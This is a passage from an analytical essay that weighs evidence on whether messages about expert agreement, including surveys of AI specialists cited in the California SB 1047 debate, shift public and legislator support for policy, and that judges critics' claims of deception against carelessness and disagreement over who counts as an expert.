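| Belief that humans cause it | 4.0 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 4.5 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 1.7 | 0.02 |

The American figures cover everyone in the study, including the control group, so they do not isolate the effect of the message. In the model that van der Linden and colleagues fitted to their data, the message raised perceived agreement by 12.8 points compared with the control group. Multiplying that by the published coefficients linking perceived agreement to belief and worry, and linking those to support, gives an increase in support of about half a point out of 100.

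In the 27-country study, the effect on support was so small that the data leaned slightly towards there being none. Combined analyses of many experiments point the same way on beliefs but differ on policy:

- *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. A single message changed perceived consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the facts by 0.12.
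- *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) pooled nine studies with 12,975 people and did find a significant increase in support for action on climate change.
- An earlier analysis that Većkalov and colleagues cite covered climate messages of several kinds, and found no effect on support.

The evidence suggests that a single message about expert agreement can raise support for a policy, but only very slightly. The effect on behaviour may sometimes be larger. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* describes a large Czech field study in which people became more likely to get a COVID-19 vaccine after receiving information about expert agreement.

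Messages about expert consensus are also less effective in political debate than in a laboratory, as Kahan, a critic of this research, has argued. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, researchers showed people the consensus message together with a real petition that denied any consensus, and the petition cancelled most of the message's effect. Warning people about such tactics preserved up to two-thirds of the effect. Rode and colleagues (2022) discuss evidence that some people resent being told what experts think, and that this resentment can reduce their support for policy. In the SB 1047 debate, anyone who quoted the extinction statement faced opponents who had letters of their own.

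Nobody seems to have published the equivalent experiment on AI, in which people learn what share of AI experts agree on something and then say whether they support a law. The effect could be larger or smaller than in the climate studies. It could be larger because the message works better on people who have not heard it before, and few people have heard what AI specialists think of third-party audits. It could be smaller because the climate message reports near-unanimity about a fact rather than a policy. When Većkalov and colleagues added that 88% of climate scientists call the situation a crisis, the addition had no further effect, and they suggest that 88% may be too low to persuade. Among AI specialists, agreement was well above 88% on audits but 78% on registering large training runs.

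*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is the closest AI study, but it tested the effect of arguments rather than consensus. It surveyed the audience at a Harvard event. Among people new to the subject, 60% rated the risk higher afterwards and none rated it lower. The few self-described experts either lowered their rating or kept it the same. The study had no control group, and people who attend an evening event about extinction are not typical.

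### Experiments with legislators

Lawmakers, unlike the public, have staff to help them weigh evidence. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) is the full report of an experiment on AI policy with state legislators, which took place in late 2021, according to The Living Library. The researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails contained expert information, some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and the rest only described the think tank. The researchers counted who clicked on the links and who signed up for or attended a webinar.

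Expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that either worked better. Engagement here meant clicking a link, which is weak evidence that a legislator would vote for a bill.

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, came closer to measuring policy views. He gave state and local policymakers established expert findings on three policy debates, none about AI. The policymakers moved both their beliefs and their policy preferences towards the evidence, even when it was awkward for their party. Adam Zelizer briefed about 75 members of a Southern legislature on randomly chosen bills. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* presents his experiment as good news about how lawmakers treat information.

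These results support the fourth premise better than the climate experiments do. If officials change their views in response to what experts tell them, a misleading account of expert opinion could influence them too. But Lee's participants read the findings as part of a survey, with no lobbyists present. In the SB 1047 debate, the two main committee analyses did not include the misworded figures.

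### Surveys and letters on the other side

Evidence against regulation should be held to the same test. Reason reports that Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz each organised a letter against SB 1047 signed by over a hundred startups. Both organisers had money at stake and were well placed to ask companies in their own networks to sign. The article presents the letters as part of a "widespread" backlash. The letters do at least as badly as the surveys on the first three premises.

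The same article contrasts the AI safety movement with "mainstream experts" and the "broader AI community", but gives no count of either. It quotes three prominent critics of the bill, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Li later co-led the California working group that reported growing evidence that people could lose control of AI models. Someone can evidently oppose one bill and still take the danger seriously, so a list of opponents doesn't show how seriously they take it.

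Li also appears in Weiss-Blatt (2026), *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, which accuses a documentary of false balance for presenting Li and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is well known for predicting AI doom, as if their views had equal standing. Weiss-Blatt may be right, but her complaint depends on knowing which views the evidence or serious opinion favors, and a decent survey would be one of the better ways to find out what serious opinion is.

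The University College London survey is the most useful one for opponents of frontier AI laws. Karanam calls it "a clear corrective" to hype about existential risk, and notes that researchers' focus on how people use AI fits techno-optimists' calls to regulate uses rather than development. Andrew Ng made the same argument against SB 1047. But the London survey had a response rate of only 4%, so a critic who quotes it after dismissing the AI Impacts survey for its 15% rate is choosing surveys by their results.

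A survey funded by an AI company or trade association would need to pass the same checks: who chose the respondents, whether the organisers published the questions, and whether they would have released an unwelcome result. Private lobbying can't be checked this way. If a company's lobbyist privately tells a senator that "engineers think this is unworkable", nobody can look up how many engineers the company asked. Advocates who rely on published surveys therefore expose themselves to criticism that their opponents can avoid by publishing nothing. That is a reason to judge the surveys by how serious their faults are, rather than dismiss them for having visible faults.

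### Deception, carelessness or disagreement

Some critics allege a deliberate plan. An opinion piece in Fast Company Middle East claims that effective altruism and a related movement "engineered" the story of AI wiping out humanity. Good evidence that the survey organisers intended to deceive would be a suppressed result, a question reworded after it produced unwelcome answers, or messages in which they discussed how to mislead. The critics instead cite funding links and shared beliefs, which establish only a motive. The public record is mostly evidence against deception, since the organisers registered plans, published their data, listed their limitations and reported results inconvenient for advocates of regulation.

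Careless uses of the surveys are easy to find. Senator Wiener's office reworded both of the survey questions it cited, the media reported the view of 81 people as that of half the profession, and scholars presented the results of a survey with a 1.5% response rate as the view of "AI experts". Survey organisers are partly responsible when their headlines encourage such errors, but all of these errors can occur without bad faith.

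The remaining disagreement is about who counts as an expert. Schuett and colleagues counted people with a record in AI safety and governance. Mitchell would add researchers in AI ethics. Narayanan and Kapoor think the safety community holds one contested position among several. There is some doubt even within the movement. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls counting experts a poor substitute for evidence. No sampling method can settle the disagreement, because someone must first decide whom to sample.

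Critics and organisers could test this objection by running a survey together. Each side would nominate respondents and approve the questions, and they would report the results separately for safety specialists, ethics researchers, company engineers and people who inspect other dangerous industries. If every group supported third-party audits, the objection would fail for audits, even if the groups' estimates of extinction risk differed. Such agreement is quite possible. AlgorithmWatch and the Future of Life Institute disagree about which dangers deserve attention, yet both want governments to act on today's most capable models. Experts may therefore agree more widely on what companies should do than on the reasons for it.
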